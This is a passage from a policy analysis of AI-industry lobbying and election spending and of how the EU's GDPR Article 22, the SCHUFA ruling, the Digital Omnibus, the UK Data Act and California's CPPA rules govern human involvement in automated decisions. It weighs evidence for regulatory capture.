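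The EU system discloses more than the American one about whom lobbyists meet. The Commission publishes the meetings that commissioners and senior officials hold with lobbyists, and the register links them to each organisation's entry. A researcher can find out which lobbyists met a particular official shortly before a proposal changed. An American lobbying report names only the chamber or agency, so if a company lobbied the House of Representatives, its report doesn't identify which of the 435 members it contacted.

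In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the digital industry's entries and put its annual lobbying spending in Brussels at €151 million, up from €113 million two years earlier. The entries give costs as ranges, so the total depends on the point chosen within each range. It also covers everything the industry lobbies on, including competition law and online advertising, and spending on the AI Act or its rules on human oversight cannot be separated out.

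### Election money

Donations to election campaigns appear in other records. Companies and individuals may give unlimited sums to super PACs, which spend on elections independently of the candidates and disclose their donors. They may also give to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups of both kinds ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is nearly five times the $37 million that POGO counted in federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024, though the two totals cover only partly overlapping sets of spenders. The donors named in the Campaign Legal Center report include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc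 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

The money goes to groups with different aims. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, supports candidates who want lighter regulation. Anthropic has funded a rival group, Public First Action, giving it $20 million in February (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026) and another $20 million in late July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). The two sides have spent against each other in a New York congressional primary.

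| Source of the money | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million planned for 2026 | Elect supporters of lighter AI regulation |
| Anthropic, through Public First Action | $40 million given | Elect supporters of AI safety rules |
| All AI industry donors | Over $180 million given | Mixed |

If the Campaign Legal Center's total includes both of Anthropic's gifts, a little over a fifth of the money went to the side that favours regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though most of it appears to be.

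A company that sincerely feared dangerous AI and one that wanted to burden smaller rivals would both donate to candidates who favour regulation, so the donations don't show which motive a company has. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle quotes, argued that companies benefit from regulation because it hinders their competitors. This is Stigler's theory applied to Anthropic, and some members of Congress share the suspicion. The details of the rules that a company asks for are better evidence, since a duty that falls only on the largest developers would be unlikely to keep newcomers out. "AI safety rules" is also a loose category, and a candidate may support testing models before release but have no view on whether a person should review a machine's decisions.

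### What 2,664 comments cite

Comments on draft rules contain the positions and reasons that lobbying reports lack. Tran and colleagues examined the evidence on AI that commenters gave federal agencies. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and selected 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. Each had to concern AI closely and to have led to a published response, such as a report or guidance, which they treated as a sign that the agency had taken the process seriously.

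The process yielded 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four fifths of them from individuals, because short comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns. The remaining 2,664 are longer, more professional submissions, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary members of the public.

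The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations. They checked its output against comments they had marked up by hand. About a fifth of the citations it reported were wrong, and it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the real ones. These errors matter for the comparison only if they were more common for some kinds of commenter than for others.

In the researchers' statistical model, doubling a comment's length multiplied the expected number of citations by about 2.4, so they compared commenters at equal length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. The right-hand column below applies their ratios to a comment of typical length.

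| Type of commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The gap between businesses and each of the last four groups is statistically significant, but the differences among those four are not. Businesses also relied on less formal sources. The model predicts that they cite 32 government documents, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited every kind of source at least twice as often.

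About half of business comments cited the business's own work, a share that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more, since an earlier study had found this in the food industry's submissions on public health. Self-citation was instead concentrated in particular organisations, with 38 of them (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) producing 55% of all self-citations. In a smaller exploratory comparison, 64% of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

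Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their results are good evidence against one version of that idea, in which companies overwhelm officials with references that nobody else can match. They also point out that the results fit poorly with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

Businesses were the largest group in the sample, with 709 comments. The comparison is weaker evidence against Wagner's original theory, because comparing comments at equal length leaves out the volume of material. A page of dense engineering detail with no footnotes would also count as containing no evidence, although an official might struggle to assess it.

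The results are even compatible with information capture through withheld knowledge. A bank that tells an agency what human review would cost relies on its own accounts, which it has not published, whereas a university researcher making the same point would have to cite a study. Few citations may mean that a company has weak evidence, or that it has evidence nobody else can see. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each citation, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also could not test influence on outcomes, since many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

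### Trade associations and the unrecorded remainder

Trade associations usually speak for the same companies, but in comments of equal length they cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did and government documents 2.3 times as often. They cited research about equally often. Tran and colleagues suggest a "division of labor" in which firms describe their experience and associations make the legal argument. Legal objections are especially useful in rulemaking because an association can raise them again in court if the agency answered them badly.

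Associations also let companies press for a change without signing the request. The marked-up draft of California's automated-decision rules, for example, came from CalChamber's lawyers, not from any named company. Federal lobbying through associations is similarly hard to attribute to particular companies. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. The coalition represents both companies on data centres, even though Anthropic and OpenAI's president fund opposing election groups. An association tends to pursue its members' shared interests, and its lobbying report does not show which member asked for what or whether any of them disagreed.

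Some influence appears in none of these records. The Lobbying Disclosure Act treats people as lobbyists for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of the time they work for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally has dinner with a senator does not meet that threshold, and neither does a consultant who plans a campaign but leaves the calls to others. Nobody has to disclose the draft wording that a lobbyist emails to a congressional aide.

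Other lobbying takes place in forums that the disclosure law does not cover. Tanglis and O'Grady cite a former chairman of the federal energy regulator whose consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition in talks at PJM, the organisation that runs the wholesale electricity market across all or part of 13 states. Companies can also shape a human-oversight duty in the committees that write technical standards, and US lobbying reports have no field for that. Lobbying of state governments falls under each state's own disclosure rules, so a company could have fought Colorado's 2026 bill on automated decisions through all six of its amendments without mentioning it in a federal report.

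## The European limit on fully automated decisions

The European Union has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 1995, and California's regulators later borrowed the concept. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Industry has had two chances to influence its wording, first when the EU negotiated the GDPR between 2012 and 2016, and again since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed a looser version.

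### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A film recommendation would not normally qualify. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee forwards the system's output but has no actual influence on the result.

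A firm may still leave such a decision entirely to a machine in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under all three exceptions, the firm may base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 therefore combines two of the forms of rule that limit autonomy. It requires a human to make the decision when no exception applies, and to be available afterwards when the firm relies on a contract or consent.

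Lawyers long disagreed about whether the article is a prohibition or only a right that people may invoke. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 10,000 applicants in a year, none of the exceptions applies, and 50 applicants object. All 10,000 refusals were unlawful if the article is a prohibition, but if it is only a right, the insurer owes a human decision only to the 50 who objected.

Breaches can lead to large fines. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined a subsidiary of the food delivery company Glovo €5 million because its rating system automatically assigned orders to couriers and deactivated their accounts. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

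### One word in the first negotiation

The Commission's first draft of the GDPR, in January 2012, restricted "measures based on profiling", the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. In March 2014 the European Parliament adopted a stricter text, under which profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. Such profiling also had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the decision. The Council's version of June 2015 covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the final law of April 2016 followed the Council.

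The word "predominantly" would have covered decisions by a bank employee who is allowed to depart from a credit score but almost never does. The same issue arose in California, where CalChamber asked the state's privacy agency to regulate only "solely automated" technology.

In 2013 LobbyPlag, a project by journalists and privacy activists, compared GDPR amendments by members of Parliament with industry papers and found passages copied word for word. But Parliament still adopted the stricter rule on profiling, which then disappeared in the Council and the closed trilogues, so the copied amendments can't explain its loss. Leaked Council papers record what governments wanted, but not what firms had asked them for. Banks, insurers and advertisers had an obvious interest in the narrower wording, and so did governments that automate tax and welfare decisions. The drafts show when "predominantly"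 was removed, but not that industry caused the removal.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice restored some of the limit's scope in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for details of her data, and it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to lend.

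The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the lender would not know how the score had come about and the agency, which did know, would have no duty to explain it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

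Suppose an agency gives a loan applicant a score of 62 out of 100, and her bank refuses everyone below 70. A bank employee confirms each refusal with a click. Before the judgment, the agency could say that it had only supplied a number, and the bank could say that its employee had made the decision. If a regulator accepted both arguments, Article 22 did not protect her. The agency's calculation now counts as the decision, because a bank that applies a fixed cut-off draws strongly on the score. The agency must show that one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the applicant can ask it for meaningful information about how the scoring works.

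If the employee instead weighs the score against income and savings and often lends to people who score 62, the bank probably doesn't draw strongly on the score, and the calculation falls outside Article 22. The judgment therefore left credit scoring legal but made it riskier for a bank to follow a score mechanically. It also made the exceptions less certain to apply, since the court doubted that Germany's scoring statute was valid as an authorising law and left that question to the German court.

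### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on privacy, cookies, data sharing and AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The EU adopted the changes to its AI Act separately in summer 2026, but the data protection part is still being negotiated.

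EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has published a table comparing the current and proposed wording of Article 22. The table also includes the later draft, dated 21 May, in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Element | GDPR in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | A "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, with exceptions | A decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in listed cases | A "right not to be subject to" such a decision, with exceptions |
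| Contract exception | The decision is necessary for a contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" | The automated processing is necessary for a contract, but a recital adds that a person need not be incapable of deciding |
| Other exceptions | Authorising law, explicit consent | The same | The same |
| Human intervention on request | Required under the contract and consent exceptions | No change | Required under the same two exceptions |

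The Commission's new opening wording would matter less than it appears to, because a decision that is lawful "only where" it meets one of three conditions would still be unlawful in all other cases. The Commission also did not change the paragraph on human intervention.

The Commission's added clause on contracts would do more. Under the 2018 guidance, a firm that relies on the contract exception has to consider whether an effective and less intrusive method exists, although the guidance accepts that a very large volume of cases can make human involvement impractical. In the loan example, a trained employee could process the application, but under the clause that would no longer count against the bank. Read literally, the exception could then cover almost any decision about a contract, since no bank can grant a loan without first deciding whether to lend. The applicant could still demand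 human intervention afterwards, but she would have to know she had that right.

The Commission described this as a clarification. In its draft recitals, it promised greater legal certainty while "preserving the same level of data protection". This is hard to check because the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

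### How well the proposal matches the lobbying

The most detailed attempt to trace the proposal to lobbyists is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). The two campaign groups set each of the Commission's changes beside quotations from lobbying papers, including consultation submissions and letters to governments.

Some provisions closely match what industry requested. DigitalEurope, a technology association, asked the Commission to clarify that coded data are not personal data when the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone from them, and the Commission proposed a rule to that effect. For Article 22, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote two submissions. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, wanted the law to permit automated decisions subject to safeguards and to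 clarify that Article 22 "is a right of the data subject and not an ex-ante prohibition", which would have reversed the court's reading in SCHUFA. CCIA, a technology association, complained that the GDPR, the AI Act and the law on platform work have overlapping definitions of automated decision-making.

The proposed text does not closely match either submission. The Commission moved toward Insurance Europe's general aim of easier automation, but it deleted the wording that framed the rule as a right, which Insurance Europe wanted to rely on, and kept a restriction that applies in advance. It did not address the overlap that CCIA described. Neither quotation includes the clause that would matter most, which concerns whether a person could have made the decision.

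Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame large technology firms in their title, but they conclude that insurance lobbying seems to have been decisive on Article 22. This is a useful admission from groups that campaign against those firms. It also fits the industry's commercial interests, since insurers and lenders routinely make decisions about individual customers. Spending totals can miss this kind of lobbying, as the two groups' own total for Brussels covers only the digital industry and so would not show what insurers spent.

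But "decisive" is stronger than the evidence supports. To show influence, the two groups would also have needed the requests that the Commission refused, earlier internal drafts, or officials' accounts of why they chose the wording. The Commission had its own reasons to loosen the rule, because it was pursuing wider deregulation in the name of competitiveness.

The two groups also overstate the effect of the change. They say the present rule requires a human in the loop, although it has three exceptions. They warn of decisions about loans and dismissals "without human intervention", although people would have kept the right to demand it. They also say that under SCHUFA, banks and insurers cannot use scores based on profiling to decide on a loan, which is broader than what the court held.

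### The Council removes the change, then restores part of it

The Council of the European Union first rejected the amendment. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted both the new Article 22 and the recital explaining it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* confirms that this would have left the current article unchanged.

EDRi, a campaign group critical of the amendment, presents this and other deletions in *The Digital Omnibus* as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities. The timing gives this account some support, since the EU's data protection authorities had delivered a joint opinion on the package on 10 February. But timing is no better evidence of these groups' influence than it is of industry's, and governments may have had their own objections to reopening the GDPR without an impact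 assessment.

The deletion lasted only until April, when the government chairing the Council proposed a new version of Article 22, which it said several delegations had demanded. Its explanatory note, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says the text keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions. However, the accompanying recital retains the Commission's main idea, that a fully automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The May draft restored the language of a right and again listed human intervention among the safeguards.

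Moving the idea from the article to a recital weakens it, because recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A bank could cite the recital in court, but the applicant could cite the requirement that the automated processing itself be necessary. Some supporters of looser rules dislike this method. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council's approach because it "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more power with regulators.

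Business groups opposed the Council's version of the package. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, called it a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. DigitalEurope and more than 30 other associations signed a joint appeal against it. When governments postponed their decision until Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, AAVIT, a Czech association that had signed the appeal, called the delay a "limited but tangible success". The appeal concerned the package as a whole, so it does not show what the associations wanted from Article 22.

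The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* mainly covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and does not mention Article 22. Article 22 is also absent from the GDPR simplifications that the Presidency listed in June in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). A summary can omit a small change, so these omissions don't show whether the May wording survived.

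The May draft is good evidence of what governments were prepared to consider on Article 22, but not of what they finally agreed, because much can change between drafts. In June the Presidency declined to add an article on using personal data to develop AI, and preferred a recital. The October mandate contains such an article, according to noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group that Max Schrems founded. Noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies.

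Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Trilogues can start only after Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until all three institutions agree on a text, the 2016 wording of Article 22 and the court's reading of it remain the law.

### Britain relaxed the rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in domestic law after leaving the EU. In 2021 a government task force of three Conservative members of parliament recommended abolishing the article, and the government consulted on doing so. Most respondents opposed abolition, and the government decided to amend the article instead. Its bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new Labour government brought back a similar reform, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

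The Act lets firms make most significant decisions by machine alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. They no longer have to show that one of the three exceptions applies. In the loan example, a British bank could automate the refusal without showing that this was necessary for a contract, but it would have to tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asked. Restrictions close to the old ones remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

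The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. An industry that wanted to escape the safeguards could lobby ministers for a broad definition of meaningful involvement, which they could adopt without a new Act.

The British change went further than the Commission's proposal and is already law. But politicians who wanted to diverge from EU rules after Brexit took the best-documented steps toward it, and the reform survived a change of government. Industry may well have encouraged those politicians.

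### Applying the three-part test

The Commission promised to preserve the existing level of protection, which provides a benchmark for judging whether its proposal served the public interest. The proposed Article 22 fell short of that promise, because some people who are now entitled to a human decision would have had only a right to request one afterwards. It is less certain that they would have been worse off. Reviewers often defer to machines, so a fast automated decision with a serious appeal may protect an applicant better than an employee who clicks "confirm". An impact assessment could have compared these two arrangements.

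The second part, a shift toward industry, holds for the Commission's proposal and the British Act, but not for EU law, which has not yet changed. The third part has the weakest support. Insurance Europe openly sought a looser rule, so its intent is clear, but the proposed wording differs from what it requested, and nothing published shows how officials arrived at that wording. The public record contains even less about industry's role in Britain.

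The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that industry tried to weaken Article 22 and that the Commission was willing to help, but it does not establish capture. If the final law follows the May draft, lenders and insurers will gain a helpful recital, while applicants will keep the right to human intervention. Even if industry were proven to have caused the change, this would probably be weak capture on Carpenter and Moss's scale, because the rule would still protect people better than having no rule.

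## California's rules on automated decisions

California's regulators had to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated. The same question had divided European lawmakers, but the California regulators explained their answer in far more detail. In 2020 the state's voters passed Proposition 24, which created the CPPA and required it to write rules on automated decisions. The agency asked for preliminary comments in February 2023, held three public sessions on its drafts in May 2024 and formally proposed the rules that November, according to the timeline in the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. By the time it adopted the rules in July 2025, it had narrowed the central definition twice.

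### One definition in three versions

These rules apply to businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans or medical care. These businesses must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the software reached its result, and assess the risks to privacy. They must also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human or another exception applies.

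Every version of the definition covered software that decides alone. The drafts differed over software that helps a person to decide.

| Date | Key words | Human decisions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, drafts for board discussion | "facilitate human decisionmaking", in whole or in part | Any that the software helps with |
| March 2024, formally proposed 22 November 2024 | "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking" | Those in which the output is a "key factor" |
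| 9 May 2025, adopted 5 to 0 on 24 July 2025 | "replace" or "substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Only those made "without human involvement" |

The 2024 wording appears in *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the final text in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. In the early drafts, having a person in the process did not exempt a business from the rules. One draft that the CPPA prepared for its board would have required businesses to disclose "the role of any human involvement".

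Suppose that software gives a job applicant 62 points out of 100, and a manager sees the score before deciding whom to hire.

| What the manager does | 2023 | 2024 | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the score a little weight among many other things | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Treats the score as the main factor, but studies the application and can overrule the software | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
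| Approves whatever the software recommends without analysing it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Never sees the application, because the software rejects everyone below 70 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Most of the lobbying concerned decisions in which a manager relies mainly on an automated score but also does real work evaluating the applicant. The 2024 draft entitled applicants in these cases to a notice and an explanation, but the final rule does not entitle them to either.

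Companies could easily have avoided even the 2024 draft rules. CDT's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) pointed out that each company would decide for itself whether a score was a key factor in a decision. An employer could rely heavily on an automated personality test to choose whom to promote, also give some weight to written reviews, and conclude that the rules did not apply.

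The CPPA narrowed other provisions in May 2025. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions, and excluded advertising. It also dropped a duty to notify people of adverse decisions and a requirement that risk assessments evaluate the need for human involvement. A few changes strengthened consumer protections. The agency deleted an exception that would have let businesses refuse opt-outs for security or fraud prevention reasons. It also required notices to explain how a business will make decisions about people who opt out, a change Consumer Reports (2025) had requested.

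### What counts as human involvement

A business's software falls outside the final definition only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

The rule still covers a business whose manager confirms 300 rejections in ten minutes. The manager may understand the scores and have full authority over hiring, but two seconds is not enough time to analyse an application.

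Both sides tried to change these conditions in the last round of comments, which the CPPA summarises and answers in *FSOR Appendix B*. Some critics wanted the text to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency refused, saying that analysing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources. Some businesses wanted reviewers to qualify if they were equipped to analyse results "when appropriate", without looking at each one. The agency refused that too, but said a reviewer need not examine "all" information. These replies are useful guidance, but the rule itself sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so an employer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether two minutes is enough.

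One commenter worried that the definition might cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The CPPA answered that such a tool is subject to the rules if a business uses it, without human involvement, to make a significant decision about a consumer.

California's Office of Administrative Law approved the package on 22 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions, and until 31 December 2027 to complete certain risk assessments. There is therefore no enforcement record yet to show how much review satisfies the agency.

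### Did the agency have authority over human decisions?

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules that let people obtain information about a business's automated decisionmaking technology, "including profiling", and opt out of its use, but it did not define the term "automated decisionmaking technology".

CalChamber argued that the 2024 draft regulated human decisions, which the agency had no authority to do. CalChamber's lawyers cited the Cambridge Dictionary to argue that "automated" means working without human control, and said that technology that only supports a decision does not make one. They added that the legislature had considered but not enacted similar duties in 2024, so the agency's "five unelected board members" should not impose them by regulation. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, also told the agency that it was overstepping its authority and turning a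 privacy law into AI regulation.

The agency replied that the law is not limited to "solely" automated decisions and also lets it adopt further rules that serve the law's purposes. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, likewise read the statute as a broad grant of authority. The words "including profiling" are the best evidence for this reading. The privacy law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's performance at work, which is different from making a decision. CalChamber's reading fits "automated decisionmaking" alone but is hard to reconcile with "including profiling." The agency narrowed the definition before any court ruled on the question.

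The agency removed references to artificial intelligence from the rules without conceding the legal argument. Disruptive Competition Project's *Lessons Learned from California’s Privacy Rulemaking*, published by the technology association CCIA, presents the final text as a shift in how the agency understood its powers. The agency's replies contradict this. It wrote that it was "exercising its discretion" in removing the references, and that the rules can still apply to personal information processed by AI. It also reserved the right to revisit the definition of automated decisionmaking technology.

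### Was the narrower rule worse for the public?

CCIA's practical argument is better than its legal one. To decide how much a score "facilitated" a manager's choice, a regulator has to reconstruct the manager's thinking. The final rule focuses on what the reviewer did, which leaves traces such as the files opened and the minutes spent on each. It has not removed the vagueness, though. The CPPA grouped together a dozen comments objecting to the new "human involvement" requirement as too vague.

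The narrower definition also gives firms a reason to employ competent reviewers, since the rule doesn't cover businesses that do. Under the 2024 draft, a business that relied mainly on a score had the same duties however carefully its staff checked the result. Smalley's *California privacy regulator approves watered-down AI rules* quotes Justin Kloczko of Consumer Watchdog as saying that the rules would "formalize humans no longer being in the loop". But the rules encourage firms to keep humans in the loop, at least if those firms would rather avoid notices and opt-outs.

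But the incentive only works if firms expect the agency to detect token review, and experiments on automation bias suggest that even conscientious reviewers defer to machines too often. On the day of the vote, the privacy group EPIC (2025) called the narrowed definition "dangerously underinclusive" and said the agency had left out essential transparency measures. The second complaint is more serious, because an applicant rejected by a manager who relied on a biased score may never learn that the score existed, and so has little chance of challenging it.

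In its statement of reasons, the CPPA wrote that it was concentrating on "a higher-risk use" at this time and making implementation simpler for businesses. It did not claim that the uses it dropped were harmless. It also wanted to harmonise its rules with privacy laws elsewhere, including Europe's. Its point about harmonisation holds for most comparable American state laws, which cover only solely automated profiling. It is less accurate for Europe, where the SCHUFA judgment had already extended the limit to scores on which a lender "draws strongly".

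### Pressure on the agency

The agency's critics and its supporters agree that the changes followed heavy lobbying. The order of events helps in judging what the lobbying achieved.

Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who had objected to the draft before the formal consultation opened, was also the main force behind Proposition 24. CalChamber quoted his remark that automated decisionmaking "is just a tool" that does not inherently affect privacy. Another member, Vinhcent Le, lost his seat in January 2025. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), 28 unions and advocacy groups described Le as a champion of consumer and worker protections who had been "unceremoniously removed". They did not say in the letter who removed him or why, so his departure is weak evidence of industry influence.

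On 19 February, the last day of the consultation, 18 members of the California Legislature from both parties told the agency to redraft all its regulations. They wrote that the agency had no authority to regulate AI, and that the package would cost $3.5 billion in its first year and $1 billion a year for the next ten, and would eliminate 98,000 jobs at the outset. They did not weigh any benefits against these costs. The dollar figures total more than $12 billion over a decade, compared with the $4.8 billion that the agency later estimated for the final package. Business groups still considered the revised version too expensive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) cited a direct cost of $1.2 billion and argued that the rules placed an unlawful burden on interstate commerce.

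In early April the board told its staff to narrow the rules. *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans*, by the government-relations firm MultiState, attributed the retreat partly to industry pushback. According to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*, Mactaggart gave another reason at the meeting: he worried that companies would file lawsuits designed to overwhelm a small agency with paperwork. If that fear influenced other members, industry could have changed the rules without persuading anyone that the draft was wrong. CalChamber had already warned that the draft was open to legal challenge.

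Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules* dates Governor Gavin Newsom's letter to 23 April, nearly three weeks after the board's instruction, so the letter cannot have caused it. But Newsom wrote of costs and unintended consequences that "my office has relayed to Agency staff over the last year", so his office had been pressing the agency privately since about the spring of 2024. The revised text appeared on 9 May.

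Several industry groups were pleased with it. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, welcomed "significant improvements" in a comment published by the CPPA (2025), and its remaining requests concerned the audits and risk assessments. BSA wanted the new definition kept. After the vote, however, CalChamber (2025) said it was disappointed and that the requests of the governor and about two dozen legislators had "fallen on deaf ears".

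That is hard to accept because CalChamber asked the agency in its February letter to limit opt-outs to significant decisions made "without human involvement", and the final definition includes those words. A trade association also has little reason to praise a rule that it might still challenge. But CalChamber did lose on some points. It had argued that a decision is not automated if a human can overturn it, but the final rule requires the human to analyse the output. The agency also kept the notices that businesses must give before using the technology, which CalChamber had wanted removed.

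### The agency's choice or the politicians'?

Smalley reports that Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, called the result a "happy medium" and acknowledged that the agency had changed the rules in response to concerns from both Newsom and industry. His acknowledgment does not settle whether industry captured the agency, because the governor and the legislators had a legitimate interest in what the agency did. Elected officials and the legislature's leaders appoint its five board members. It would also be a problem if the agency ignored all of them, and Carpenter and Moss are more reluctant to find capture in the choices of people whom voters can remove.

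This defence is weaker than it looks. The 18 members are 15% of the legislature's 120, and the legislature as a body took no position. Proposition 24 also lets the legislature amend the privacy law by ordinary vote only in ways that further the law's purpose of protecting privacy, so elected officials who wanted a weaker rule could get it more easily by writing to the agency than by passing a statute.

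Companies also lobby elected officials. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, told KQED that it was unfortunate to see "a lot of the industry talking points" in the governor's letter. The legislators' letter resembles CalChamber's filing of the previous day. Both argue that Proposition 24 never mentions artificial intelligence, and CalChamber keeps a copy of the letter on its advocacy website. Neither the governor's letter nor the legislators' shows who asked for it or helped to write it, and the signatories may have agreed with CalChamber already. California is home to many of the largest AI companies, so a governor has reasons to protect the industry even without lobbying.

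If industry did work through elected officials, a study of the agency's consultation file would miss most of the influence. The file would show the regulator giving way to politicians, but the industry requests that persuaded those politicians would be in other offices' records.

### A bill to require human review at work

While the agency was finishing its rules, the legislature was considering Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, or to deactivate one who works through an app. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information. The bill would also have required employers to tell workers about the automated systems they used.

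SB 7 would have restored some of the coverage that the agency gave up. For example, a manager might dismiss a warehouse worker mainly because of a productivity score. The agency's final rule does not cover that decision if the manager analyses the score and the worker's file, so the employer owes the worker no notice. SB 7 would have required both the analysis and the notice. It would also have applied to public employers and to small firms that the privacy law does not cover.

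CalChamber led a coalition of business groups against the bill. The groups told legislators that it would be costly for employers and that it was too broad, because its duties would apply to ordinary workplace software as well as to systems that could lead to someone losing a job. The coalition letter that EPIC published in April had already described such opposition, noting that many of the groups telling the agency to defer to the legislature were also fighting bills on automated decisions there.

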